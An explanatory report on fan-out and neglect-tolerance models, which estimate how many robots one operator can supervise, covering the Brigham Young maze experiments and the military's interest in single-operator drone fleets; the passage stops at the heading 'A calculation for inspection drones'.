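# Fan-Out and Neglect-Tolerance Models of How Many Robots One Operator Can Supervise

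## What the models estimate and why armed forces want the number

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working at an acceptable level. Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate it from how long a robot performs well without attention and how long the operator needs to get it working well again once it stops. The models came from university experiments in the early 2000s, mostly with small ground robots navigating around obstacles. Armed forces now face the same question because a military drone usually still occupies at least one trained person, and the United States plans to buy drones by the tens of thousands.

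On November 19, 2026, the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program to develop software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), evaluators favored software that works with any make of vehicle and helps an operator task, manage and understand many of them. The department did not say how many vehicles one person should handle, and it will publish the competition's results only at the end. A fan-out model can estimate that number before the system is used in the field.

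The program began in January 2026 as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, wants software that turns a commander's ordinary-language statement of intended effects, limits, timing and priorities into instructions for each machine (DIU 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group co-sponsors the contest, added that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. That understanding takes time, and the operator has less time for each vehicle as the number of vehicles grows.

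Armed forces want one operator to supervise several robots mainly to save labor. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reported that at least one trained operator currently directs each drone by remote control for all but the most basic tasks. Many uncrewed aircraft need two people, according to the survey chapter *Teams*: a pilot to navigate and a second operator to run the cameras and other sensors. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). If a twentieth of those flew at once with one operator each, they would need 3,000 operators.

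European manufacturers make a similar pitch. According to EDR Magazine's *Thales demonstrates its capacity to deploy drone swarms*, the use of drones in battle is limited by the need for one operator per drone and for a secure data link throughout the mission. Thales, a French defense company, has since begun flight trials of a system that puts a group of drones under one operator, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports. Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) describes an October 2024 test in which two drones flew a joint surveillance mission with a human only supervising.

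In a Pentagon experiment on January 8, 2026, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The software company Auterion, which coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. So one person can direct four drones through one short attack. Fan-out is closer to a measure of how many such groups that person could run for an afternoon, with drones failing and targets appearing at inconvenient times.

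### Supervising instead of steering

In teleoperation, an operator watches a robot's video and steers it with a joystick, and the robot does nothing useful without a stream of commands. Under supervisory control, the operator gives the robot a goal or a list of points to visit, lets it work, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers had already adopted supervisory control for robots so far away that commands arrive after a delay.

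Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, noticed that supervising several robots creates much the same problem as a communication delay. They put the delay in communicating with Mars at around 45 minutes, with the Moon at around 5 seconds, and between their own laptop and robot at around half a second. When an operator turns from robot A to robot B, robot A also goes without input for a while. The operator chooses this delay, but robot A still has to operate through it. A robot that can manage on its own through a long communication delay can therefore also manage while its operator is busy elsewhere.

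They drew this as a neglect curve, which plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since it last had attention. The curve for a hand-steered robot starts high and drops almost vertically. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat but lower, because the robot can do fewer of the things its operator might want; theirs could only wander and map its surroundings. A robot following waypoints lies in between and does well until the waypoints run out.

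In simulations with 32 students, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) found in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* that a hand-steered robot's performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because people let go of the joystick to use the mouse and the robot stopped. Half a second is too short to look after a second robot. If the robots are more autonomous, the operator can attend to them in turns, but each one is neglected while the operator attends to another.

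### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is the average time an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the average time an operator needs to bring one robot back to good performance, including working out what is wrong. For a given threshold, the two times together describe the robot's neglect tolerance, which is how well it keeps performing without attention.

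Suppose a robot runs for 60 seconds alone and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The operator spends the first 20 seconds on robot A, then 20 seconds each on robots B, C and D. By then 80 seconds have passed, robot A has used up its 60 seconds alone, and the operator goes back to it. The operator can attend to three other robots while A runs, so the fan-out is four. With a fifth robot, the operator would get back to A only after 100 seconds, and each robot would stand idle for 20 seconds in every round.

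The four-robot schedule has no slack. The operator never rests, two robots never need help at once, and each robot's neglect time runs out exactly when its turn comes. *Teams* therefore treats fan-out as an upper bound, and only as a guideline for designers. Later models subtract the time that robots spend waiting.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a car and a factory robot to illustrate the two ends of the scale. A driver can hardly look away from a moving car, so one person drives one car. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for days or months, so one technician can keep a great many of them going. Olsen and Wood wanted to measure how much further a machine's automation stretches one person's attention, and they did not regard autonomy as an end in itself.

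Fan-out depends heavily on the threshold for acceptable performance. An operator who accepts a slower search or a few wrong turns can leave each robot alone for longer and supervise more of them. Two people could therefore study the same robots and correctly arrive at different fan-outs because they set different thresholds.

### The Brigham Young work and the 2003 metrics

Most of these ideas come from the computer science department at Brigham Young University in Utah. Its 2001 prototype let one person control two real wheeled robots from a laptop, at levels of autonomy ranging from joystick steering to free wandering. A simple queue showed which robot needed attention. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund the 2003 study with the 32 students.

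In the same year, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* turned the ideas into a set of linked measures. The first is task effectiveness, which is how well the human and the robots do the job, such as finding targets or covering ground. The second is robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. In the example above, a robot needs 20 seconds out of every 80, so its attention demand is a quarter, and the other three quarters are the operator's free time. Fan-out is one divided by the attention demand, which again gives four.

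An engineer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening the interaction, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that lengthening neglect time can be counterproductive. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this does not help if the robot has to get somewhere fast. Another robot might reason for itself for long stretches but need its instructions written in formal logic. Writing them could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time than before.

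Olsen and Goodrich also divided the interaction into four steps: the operator chooses which robot to help, grasps its situation, plans what it should do, and expresses the plan through the controls. Using the controls is seldom the slow part. They suspected that grasping the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are, and they expected this step to take more effort as robots are added, because the operator has more to survey and remember. In the earlier example, if supervising four robots lengthens each interaction from 20 seconds to 25, each robot takes 25 seconds out of every 85, and fan-out drops from 4 to 3.4.

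Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, extended the approach by using neglect tolerance to work out what an operator could do with the time that autonomy frees up. Not everyone accepts this framing, and *Teams* records the alternative of fixing the number of robots and working out how many people are needed to manage them well, if those people can hand robots over to one another. That version may be more useful to a commander who already has the drones.

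### Watching video and answering alerts

The early experiments were mostly about moving robots from one place to another. A surveillance drone must also find things, and better autopilots do little to help the person who has to look at the images. If a target may appear at any moment, the operator can hardly look away, so the neglect time of the watching task is close to zero even while the aircraft flies itself. *Teams* allows for this by recognizing that one person may manage several robots while someone else still has to interpret the sensor data. Some researchers go further and consider fan-out a badly posed question for robots that mainly gather information.

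With onboard detection, software on the drone finds possible targets in the drone's camera images, so the drone does not have to send continuous video. It sends an alert when it finds a possible target or needs help. The operator then reviews the alert, which means checking it and making a decision. Between alerts, the operator can attend to other drones.

Military plans already include this technology. DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* lists computer vision and automatic target recognition (ATR) among its areas of work. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) includes robotic sentries with cameras and acoustic sensors, along with small tethered drones, that send automated alerts to the command system. Airbus (2026) has demonstrated teamed drones that detect and then identify objects, with the stated aim of reducing the operator's workload.

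Olsen and Goodrich described the trade-off in 2003 with the example of a security guard watching a bank of cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn for an equal time, a fast intruder can slip past while the guard is looking at another camera. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard spends almost no effort choosing, but in a windstorm the guard will repeatedly see trees waving in the parking lot.

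False alarms of this kind take up a drone operator's review time just as real targets do. Missed targets take up none, so a detector that misses many of them can make the operator's workload look light. A fan-out for drones with onboard detection therefore means little without a figure for how many targets the drones miss. An operator who gets an alert from a drone they last thought about ten minutes ago also has to work out what is around the target, which they would already know if they had been watching the drone's video. Olsen and Goodrich thought automatic selection might lengthen this step, since the operator does not know why the system picked that robot.

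How much an alert demands of the operator also depends on who has the authority to act. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop a machine that otherwise acts on its own. In 2001, Goodrich and his colleagues drew on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older ten-step scale. At one end, the operator chooses a task and hands it to the computer, and at the other, the computer chooses and performs the task without any input. With a human in the loop, each alert that calls for action adds a review to the operator's queue. Moving the human onto the loop raises the calculated number of drones per operator because the drones can act without waiting for a review, but part of that gain may consist of decisions that nobody checked.

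### What the arithmetic assumes

The simple calculation of four robots per operator relies on three assumptions, all of them reasonable for a robot in a corridor.

The fan-out model assumes that the robots are independent, with each doing its own job and needing help at its own time. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assumed independent tasks. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) treats independent robots as the simplest case and notes that bottlenecks form when several robots need attention at once. The four drones in the January 2026 experiment were not independent, because the leader identified targets and the other three attacked them. This coordination can save the operator work, since one instruction covers all four drones, but a problem with the leader may affect the whole group.

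The calculation also assumes that the two times are stable. Olsen and Goodrich assumed that a robot has a characteristic neglect curve for a given kind of problem. In their example of a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks, the curve stays the same in a larger field if the obstacles are equally dense. If the obstacles are denser, the robot gets stuck sooner and its neglect time falls. A time measured on one test range therefore holds for places of similar difficulty.

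Finally, a robot has to be able to wait for the operator. In the 2003 simulations, a robot that ran out of waypoints stopped until the operator came back, and it lost only some progress. A drone waiting in the air keeps draining its battery, and the vehicle it has found may drive off. The operator may also be free to help but unable to reach the drone. The Pentagon's guidance to companies in the Orchestrator contest allows for broken connections and requires the software to show accurately which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control."

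## Measuring how long a robot can be left alone

The earlier example assumed a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, but for a real robot someone has to measure both.

Olsen and Goodrich suggested two ways to measure neglect time. The first is to put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes good progress without help. The result depends only on the robot and its surroundings. But in their experiments, people often stepped in before the robot had detected any problem, for instance because they saw it wandering into a dead end. So the second way is to watch people use the robot and time how long it runs after each instruction until they give another or its performance drops below the threshold. This is more realistic, but an operator who distrusts the robot will step in sooner, so the result also depends on the operator. Olsen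 and Wood later measured activity time instead, which is the average time a robot makes useful progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching.

In their 2005 study, Crandall and colleagues compromised by having people operate the robot while a computer controlled when they could return to it.

### One robot and a distraction

The main experiment took place in simulated mazes and went as follows:

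1. The participant practices in a training maze until they feel ready.
2. The participant guides a robot toward a goal for as long as they like, then clicks a button to leave it.
3. The computer picks a neglect time at random and locks the participant out of that robot until the time has passed.
4. Meanwhile, the participant guides a second robot or, if both robots are locked, solves two-digit additions and subtractions.
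5. The computer hands the first robot back as soon as its time is up and the participant is free, and the cycle repeats for ten minutes.

The distraction is called a secondary task. Without one, participants could keep watching the robot and thinking about it while supposedly neglecting it. Arithmetic takes up the attention and short-term memory they would need to do this. The second robot also distracted them and doubled the amount of data from each session.

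An earlier experiment had shown that a secondary task can reveal how much attention a robot needs. Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, had four people drive a real robot around the top floor of a university building while doing arithmetic. With an ordinary joystick, they spent 38% of their time on the arithmetic. When the robot helped steer around obstacles, they spent 57% of their time on the arithmetic and finished the course faster.

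To draw a curve of performance over time, the researchers needed to know how well the robot was doing at every moment. They compared its progress toward the goal with the progress it could have made at its top speed of 30 inches per second:

performance = reduction in distance to the goal ÷ (30 inches per second × time elapsed)

A robot that gets 15 inches closer to the goal in one second scores 0.5. A robot standing still scores 0, and one driving away from the goal at full speed scores −1. The researchers measured distance along the shortest route through the maze, so a robot that drives into a dead end gets a negative score even if the goal is just behind the wall. They also estimated the complexity of the robot's surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many intersections and how much clutter its sensors detected.

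Forty computer science and engineering students took part, none of whom had driven the robots before. They used three kinds of control. In teleoperation, they steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. With point-to-point commands, they told the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn left. With scripted routes, they clicked a series of waypoints on a map and the robot drove to each in turn.

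The neglect times ranged from 10 to 60 seconds for scripted routes and from 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point commands. In teleoperation, however, participants had little reason to leave the robot, because it stops almost as soon as the operator leaves. Crandall and Goodrich explain in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the computer therefore ended each turn at the joystick after ten seconds.

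### From two curves to two times

The researchers sorted the performance scores by how long ago the operator had left the robot or returned to it. The average scores after the operator left form the neglect curve, and those after the operator returned form a recovery curve, which usually rises as the operator works out what is wrong and gives new instructions. The 2005 study calls them the neglect impact and interface efficiency curves.

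The measurer has to choose a performance threshold to get a neglect time from the first curve. In a fairly simple maze, with a complexity of 0.2, the average performance of a point-to-point robot fell from 0.6 to 0.15 during 30 seconds of neglect. If it fell at a steady 0.015 per second, a threshold of 0.3 gives a neglect time of 20 seconds, while a threshold of 0.45 gives only 10 seconds for the same robot and maze.

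The operator has to turn back sooner than that, because they need a moment to see where the robot is and what it is doing, and its performance keeps falling in the meantime. For point-to-point robots, this switch of attention took a couple of seconds. If it takes two, the operator has to turn back after 18 seconds with the lower threshold and after 8 seconds with the stricter one, so switching uses a tenth of the available time in the first case and a fifth in the second. The researchers estimated the delay from how long performance took to start climbing again, and they warned that the estimate may not always be accurate.

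They also left out the time an operator needs to notice that a robot needs help, because the computer handed the robot back on schedule. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a robot that sometimes got stuck while they did arithmetic. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to notice and help a stopped robot if it followed waypoints than if they were steering it, but the difference disappeared when an alarm sounded and an icon flashed. An interaction time measured with the 2005 procedure is therefore more realistic for a system with reliable alerts than for one without them.

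The researchers measured interaction time as the average time that operators spent with a robot after neglecting it for exactly the chosen neglect time. The two times have to match because a longer absence can make the next interaction longer. With scripted routes, operators spent about as long with a robot after 40 seconds of neglect as after 20, often just checking that it was still on its way. After 60 seconds, the robot had more often reached its goal and needed a whole new route, so the interaction took considerably longer. Point-to-point robots recovered in much the same way after 10, 20 or 30 seconds of neglect. Crandall concluded that their operators were relying on the screen, not memory, to catch up.

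A stricter threshold does not always improve the robot's average performance. For the point-to-point robot in the simple maze, performance rose until the robot took up about half of the operator's time, then fell slightly. At 30% of the operator's time, performance was only a little below its peak. Fan-out is one divided by the share of the operator's time that each robot takes up, so accepting that small loss raises the calculated fan-out from two robots to just over three.

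### How the three kinds of control compare

In mazes of moderate complexity (0.35), teleoperated robots reached their best performance within a few seconds of the operator's return, about ten seconds sooner than robots with the other two kinds of control. After 30 seconds alone, however, a robot on a scripted route still performed at about 40% of its capacity, while the other two types were at or near zero.

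The scripted robots' performance even improved for the first few seconds after the operator left, because operators often moved on while a robot was still turning toward its next waypoint and had not begun to drive. Some of the robot's recovery therefore happened during time counted as neglect, so the recovery curve alone makes scripted control look worse than it is.

More complex mazes lowered the point-to-point robots' performance most. At a complexity of 0.6, it started at about 0.42 and fell nearly to zero in 12 seconds. If we again assume a linear decline, performance drops below 0.3 after about three and a half seconds. If switching takes two of those seconds, the operator can look away for only a second and a half. Performance is already below the stricter threshold of 0.45 when the operator leaves.

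Crandall traced this to the design of the commands. The robot could hold only one instruction at a time, so it needed a new one after almost every intersection, and point-to-point control became an awkward form of teleoperation. The robot could also turn so far while avoiding clutter that it drove back the way it had come without detecting the mistake. Operators responded by watching the robots for longer, but the robots still performed worse than in simple mazes.

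With scripted routes, complexity reduced performance less because each extra intersection required only one more click from the operator. After 60 seconds of neglect, the robots were still making some progress on average at all levels of complexity. But this kind of control needs a good map, and a robot could get stuck if an obstacle lay between it and the next waypoint. Teleoperation also worked fairly well in complex mazes because a person was making the decisions, but it required almost constant attention. Its average performance peaked at between 0.5 and 0.6 at a complexity of 0.2, and at about 0.4 at a complexity of 0.7.

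### From the simulator to a real building

In the simulator, scripted routes were better than point-to-point commands in almost every respect. Crandall and colleagues then repeated the measurements with a real wheeled robot in a condemned building, using boxes as obstacles. Eight students who had driven the robot before took part, with Tetris as the distraction.

On the real robot, scripted routes still tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point commands now produced higher peak performance. The main reason was that the robot did not know its own position precisely, so a waypoint the operator placed correctly on the map could end up in the wrong spot in the building. Someone who had relied on the simulator would have picked scripted routes without realizing that they meant somewhat lower peak performance.

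Crandall's arithmetic experiment also suggests that simulated robots are easier to neglect. He repeated it with seven people in a simulated building that resembled the real one. With the ordinary joystick, people averaged 84% of the best possible speed in the simulator, compared with 63% in the real building, and they spent 64% of their time on arithmetic instead of 38%. The simulator had shorter network delays and no sensor noise. The size of the gap is uncertain because so few people took part and they may have differed in skill. Crandall expected only the general trends, not the measured values, to carry over to the real world.

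Forty participants are a lot to recruit every time a robot or its software changes, so Crandall tested a smaller version that used the data from only three participants for each kind of control and smoothed the curves more heavily. The performance values were usually within 0.2 of those from the full study, and the comparison between kinds of control came out much the same. This is accurate enough for choosing between designs but less useful for calculating how many robots one operator can supervise, because if performance falls by 0.015 per second, an error of 0.2 shifts the neglect time by 13 seconds.

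### Predicting how a team of three robots performs

If neglect and interaction times describe a robot well, measurements of single robots should predict how a team will perform. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) tested this with one operator and three simulated robots. Some robots took point-to-point commands. For the others, the operator placed a marker on the map and the robot found its own way there, exploring if necessary.

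The researchers obtained the curves for each kind of control by having thirteen people complete the secondary-task procedure. For every threshold, the curves give a neglect time, an interaction time and an average performance. The researchers then searched for the combination of thresholds that gave the three robots the highest average performance without requiring more than 100% of the operator's time. From that performance, they calculated how long the team would need to finish its task. For example, if each robot has to travel 3,000 inches and performs at 0.5, it covers 15 inches per second and needs 200 seconds.

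A second group of 23 people (24 in the 2005 study, which reports the same test) then supervised three robots at once. Three goals were always on the map, any robot could collect any goal, and a session ended once the robots had collected nine. The researchers tested all four possible mixes of the two control types at three levels of complexity.

The model's predicted times were mostly close to the observed times, and it ranked the teams almost correctly. Teams with more robots that navigated on their own finished sooner. The evidence is encouraging but imprecise, since each average came from only 9 to 15 sessions and the results were not statistically significant.

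In the most complex mazes, people managing teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much faster than the model had predicted. They had stopped attending to the robots in turn and switched to what the researchers call a zone defense. They spread the robots across the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot without a goal nearby. This worked because the robots could stand in for one another, which the model did not allow for. Goodrich and colleagues took it as a sign that operators change their whole way of managing robots when the workload gets too high.

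In these cases, the model had predicted that three robots would achieve no more than two would. The predicted finishing time was wrong, but the prediction of overload was arguably correct, since the operators coped by leaving robots idle. Idle robots do not count toward fan-out, so a team can finish faster than predicted without its operator having a higher fan-out.

### What a measurer has to declare

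Interpreting a neglect time requires knowing the conditions under which it was measured, and similar names can refer to different quantities. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who help automated vehicles past road works, reports a "neglected time" for each request, which is how long a stopped vehicle waits before the operator starts to help. This time rose with the number of requests. Fan-out research calls it wait time, whereas neglect time does not depend on how many other robots the operator has to look after.

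The threshold should be stated, along with whether it is a fixed value or a share of the robot's best performance. Crandall used 50% and 70% of the best performance at each level of complexity. For the point-to-point robots, 50% meant a score of about 0.3 in the simple maze and about 0.21 in the complex one, or speeds toward the goal of 9 and about 6 inches per second. A robot in difficult surroundings can thus meet the same percentage while performing noticeably worse.

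A single complexity score is not enough to describe the environment. Crandall's scale gave intersections and clutter roughly equal weight, and over the middle of the range, robots' performance while operators were attending to them hardly changed with the score. The trend was clearer when he used clutter alone. Someone who wants to reuse a neglect time would do better with a plain description of the environment, such as how dense the obstacles were and how often the robot had to choose a direction.

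Training also affects the result. Crandall and colleagues advise measuring with operators who have the same skills as the people who will use the system. Their participants were novice students in the large simulation, experienced students in the condemned building and novices of all ages in the three-robot test, so the times from one study cannot be assumed to hold in another. They also did not examine how the choice of distraction changes interaction time, which may be shorter or longer when an operator returns from arithmetic than when they return from another robot in trouble.

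Finally, the measurer has to decide whether to use the average or the worst-case neglect time. Suppose a robot runs for 110 seconds half of the time and gets stuck after 10 seconds the other half. Its average neglect time is 60 seconds, so with an interaction time of 20 seconds the calculated fan-out is four. But an operator who comes back every 60 seconds will find the robot stuck on half of the visits. If the calculation instead uses 10 seconds, which the robot almost always manages, the fan-out is only 1.5.

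The 2005 study mentions a stricter standard of this kind, in which the operator returns while they can still be 90% confident that the robot has not failed. Whether a robot can meet it depends on what counts as failure. At a complexity of 0.25, teleoperated robots scored 0.2 or better only about 70% of the time, even after ten seconds of the operator's full attention. For most of the rest, they were standing still, turning on the spot or driving around an obstacle. If every such moment counted as a failure, even a robot with the operator's full attention would miss the 90% standard.

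## Calculating fan-out and checking it against what operators achieve

Once someone has measured a robot's neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), the calculation is short. Crandall and colleagues use this formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

The ratio is the number of interactions that fit into the time one robot runs alone, and the 1 added to it accounts for that robot. The earlier figures of 60 and 20 seconds again give a fan-out of 60/20 + 1 = 4.

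Olsen and Wood start from activity time (AT) instead, which ends when the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = AT ÷ IT

The two formulas can give different answers because a robot may go on working while the operator deals with it. In the earlier examples, the car keeps moving while its driver steers, whereas the factory robot stands still while the technician sets it up. Olsen and Wood define overlap as the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working, and they relate the times like this:

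AT = overlap × IT + NT

If the robot in the example works throughout the interaction, the overlap is 1 and the activity time is 20 + 60 = 80 seconds. Dividing by the interaction time of 20 seconds gives four robots, the same result as the other formula gives. If the robot stands still until the operator has finished, the overlap is 0, the activity time is 60 seconds and the result is three robots.

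Both answers are correct, but they count different things. The operator looks after four robots in either case, but when there is no overlap, one is always stopped for instructions, so only three are working at any moment. The formulas never differ by more than one robot. That hardly matters to a technician with 30 machines, but for someone who can manage only two drones, it may mean that one is working instead of two.

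The result is often not a whole number. Suppose the overlap is complete, the interaction time is 20 seconds and the neglect time is 70 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 4.5. The operator can keep four robots going with ten seconds to spare in each round. With a fifth, a round takes 100 seconds and each robot works for 90 of them, so on average 4.5 robots are working. Adding more robots lengthens the queue but doesn't raise that average. With ten, a round takes 200 seconds and each robot still works for 90, so the average is still 4.5.

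### Teams of different robots

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to interact with every other robot in the team. Take three invented robots:

| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait while the operator serves the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 60 s | 20 s | 45 s |
| Drone | 100 s | 30 s | 35 s |
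| Legged robot | 45 s | 15 s | 50 s |

The wheeled robot and the drone can wait long enough, but the legged robot stops five seconds before its turn, so the team fails.

In their 2003 experiment, Crandall and colleagues used a looser test, which requires only that the robots' shares of the operator's time total no more than 100%. The same team passes this test because its shares of 25%, 23% and 25% total 73%.

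The tests disagree because the stricter one has the operator visit every robot once per round. If the operator instead returns to the legged robot after visiting each of the other two, the legged robot never waits more than 30 seconds. The wheeled robot then waits exactly 60 seconds and the drone 50, so the operator can manage all three. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found in simulations that a well-chosen order of visits lets one person supervise more robots than the formula predicts, especially when some interactions take much longer than others.

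The looser test can also pass a team for which no schedule works. A robot that runs for 10 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of attention takes up a third of the operator's time. Adding it to the drone above brings the total to only 56%, but the robot will stop during every 30-second interaction with the drone. One operator can't supervise a team that fails the looser test and can supervise one that passes the stricter test. For a team in between, someone has to check whether a workable schedule exists.

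These calculations use average times, so even in a team that passes, robots will sometimes need help at the same time. When a team fails, operators may change their approach. Goodrich and colleagues later explained that the operators who switched to the zone defense had robots that could not run on their own long enough to be served in turn.

### Why the first neglect times were too long

To test whether the formula describes what people do, Olsen and Wood began with neglect times measured on simulated robots without users. These times did not fit the fan-outs that people achieved, and after reviewing videotapes of the sessions, Olsen and Wood concluded that the times were consistently too long.

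Operators stepped in before a robot reached a dead end and gave it nearby goals that they were sure it could reach, so it soon needed another command. The researchers also had no good measure of how much the robot's work overlapped with the operator's attention.

Activity time avoids these problems because it is measured while people operate the robots. If an operator gives short, cautious commands, the activity time is short too. It is also easy to record, at least for simple robots. The ones in this simulation got closer to their goals whenever they moved, so the computer only had to log when each robot was moving. A more capable robot may move away from its goal for a good reason, such as avoiding a threat, which makes its progress harder to judge.

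A manufacturer cannot measure activity time on an empty test range, and activity time may change when a different person takes over the same robots.

### Counting the robots that are working

To check the formula, Olsen and Wood also needed to observe fan-out directly. The obvious method is to add robots until the team stops getting more done. This measures the real benefit of each extra robot, but it takes a long time. If performance could plateau anywhere from 4 to 12 robots, the experimenter has to test many people with each team size, on tasks that may last from 20 minutes to several hours.

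Olsen and Wood chose an easier method, which is to give each operator far more robots than anyone could handle and count at regular intervals how many are active. The average of these counts is the estimate of fan-out. The surplus robots may distract the operator a little, but Olsen and Wood thought this would not spoil comparisons between designs. The count does not show whether the active robots are doing anything useful, so the method also needs a task with enough work for all of them.

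The researchers use the term "task saturation" for when a task runs out of useful jobs for robots before the operator runs out of attention. For example, three robots cannot reach a single target any sooner than the nearest one can. Crowding has the same effect. In the early tests, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where only a few could get moving, and people concentrated on the leaders and left the rest behind. The researchers fixed this by spreading the robots around the edge, although they admitted this is less realistic for a search.

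They also hid every part of the maze that no robot had visited. When the whole maze was visible, people only had to plan routes to known targets, and the task saturated much earlier. Even in the hidden mazes, the number of active robots rose as people got them moving and fell as less remained to explore. An average over the whole run therefore understates how many robots a person kept active during the busiest part.

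Interaction time was the remaining problem, because most of it goes on inside the operator's head, where a computer cannot time it. Olsen and Wood therefore rearranged the formula and calculated the interaction time from the two quantities they could observe:

interaction effort = AT ÷ fan-out

They called the result interaction effort and gave it no units, because they did not want to claim that it was an exact time. It is meant for comparing interfaces. If one design has a lower interaction effort than another, people need less attention to run the same robots with it.

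The calculation cannot confirm the formula by itself, since any pair of measurements will produce some value for interaction effort. The formula can be tested by having people use the same controls to direct robots of different abilities. The robots' activity times and fan-outs should differ, but the interaction effort should stay the same.

### The maze races

The robots came in three types, and people directed each robot by dragging a small square to its destination. The simple robot drove straight toward the square and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot could work its way around small obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. The planning robot could sense everything within a certain radius and find the shortest path through that area, so it got stuck only in larger dead ends.

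Olsen and Wood first paid students to do the task individually. Some took the money without trying very hard, and videotapes showed that they could easily have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood then put eight people in a room and had them compete for cash prizes, which produced higher and more consistent fan-outs. A fan-out measured with unmotivated participants can therefore be too low.

Each person had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets as quickly as possible. Everyone ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types. The researchers held one competition in mazes where obstacles filled 35% of the space and another in mazes with 22%:

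| Robot type | Obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the denser mazes, the planning robots had more than three times the activity time and fan-out of the simple robots. Interaction effort hardly changed, as the formula predicts. With fewer obstacles, every type of robot ran longer between commands and fan-out rose, most for the planning robots, which reached 9.09.

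Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in interaction effort between the robot types in either competition. Each competition had only eight people, so the effort may still have differed. In the sparser mazes, the highest value was about a quarter above the lowest.

A more demanding check is to use the interaction effort from the denser mazes to predict fan-out in the sparser ones. Dividing the new activity times by the old interaction efforts gives 1.6, 4.1 and 8.4 robots, compared with the observed 1.8, 3.4 and 9.1. The ranking is correct, and the largest error is a little over a fifth. This is quite good for such a simple formula, but using it this way still requires measuring the activity time in the new surroundings.

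The robots in these races also never crashed or broke down, so people had more reason to trust them than they would have with real machines. Olsen and Wood expected this to lengthen the activity times without invalidating the formula.

### Where the formula broke down

The researchers then repeated the races in the denser mazes with a worse interface. They reduced the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so the maze no longer fit on the screen and people had to scroll. Interaction effort rose by 25% for the bouncing robots, 26% for the planning robots and 46% for the simple ones. The planning robots' fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97, so an operator could supervise about one fewer robot, although the robots had not changed.

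This supports the use of interaction effort to compare interfaces. However, the formula predicts the same effort for all three types, but the simple robots' effort was now significantly higher than that of the other two. Their fan-out had dropped to 1.12, which means people were spending nearly all their time on a single robot. Olsen and Wood saw that these people planned very little and mostly entered one command after another. With more capable robots, people spent more of their time planning.

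In the last competition, the researchers varied the robots' speed, which changes their activity time but not their abilities or controls. As the bouncing robots' speed rose from 3 to 15, their activity time fell from 13.54 to 4.04 and their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, which means people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

The bouncing robots' interaction effort also fell steadily, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute this to operators needing less time to choose a robot and grasp its situation when fewer robots are active, while planning and entering the command take as long as before.

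So interaction time depends partly on fan-out, which the formula uses it to calculate. Someone who measured interaction effort with the fastest bouncing robots and applied it to the slowest would predict a fan-out of 5.4, about 20% more than people achieved. The error is likely to grow as the tested team and the team of interest become less alike.

The planning robots do not fit this pattern, since they had the highest fan-out in the sparser mazes and the lowest interaction effort. They may have saved people enough planning to make up for the extra monitoring. If so, better autonomy raises fan-out both by lengthening activity time and by shortening interaction.

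The speed races also support Olsen and Goodrich's warning that slowing robots down can be counterproductive. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives a rough measure of how much ground they covered together. For the bouncing robots, this was about 13 at the lowest speed and 24 at the highest, even though people kept fewer than half as many robots moving at the highest speed.

### A calculation for inspection drones

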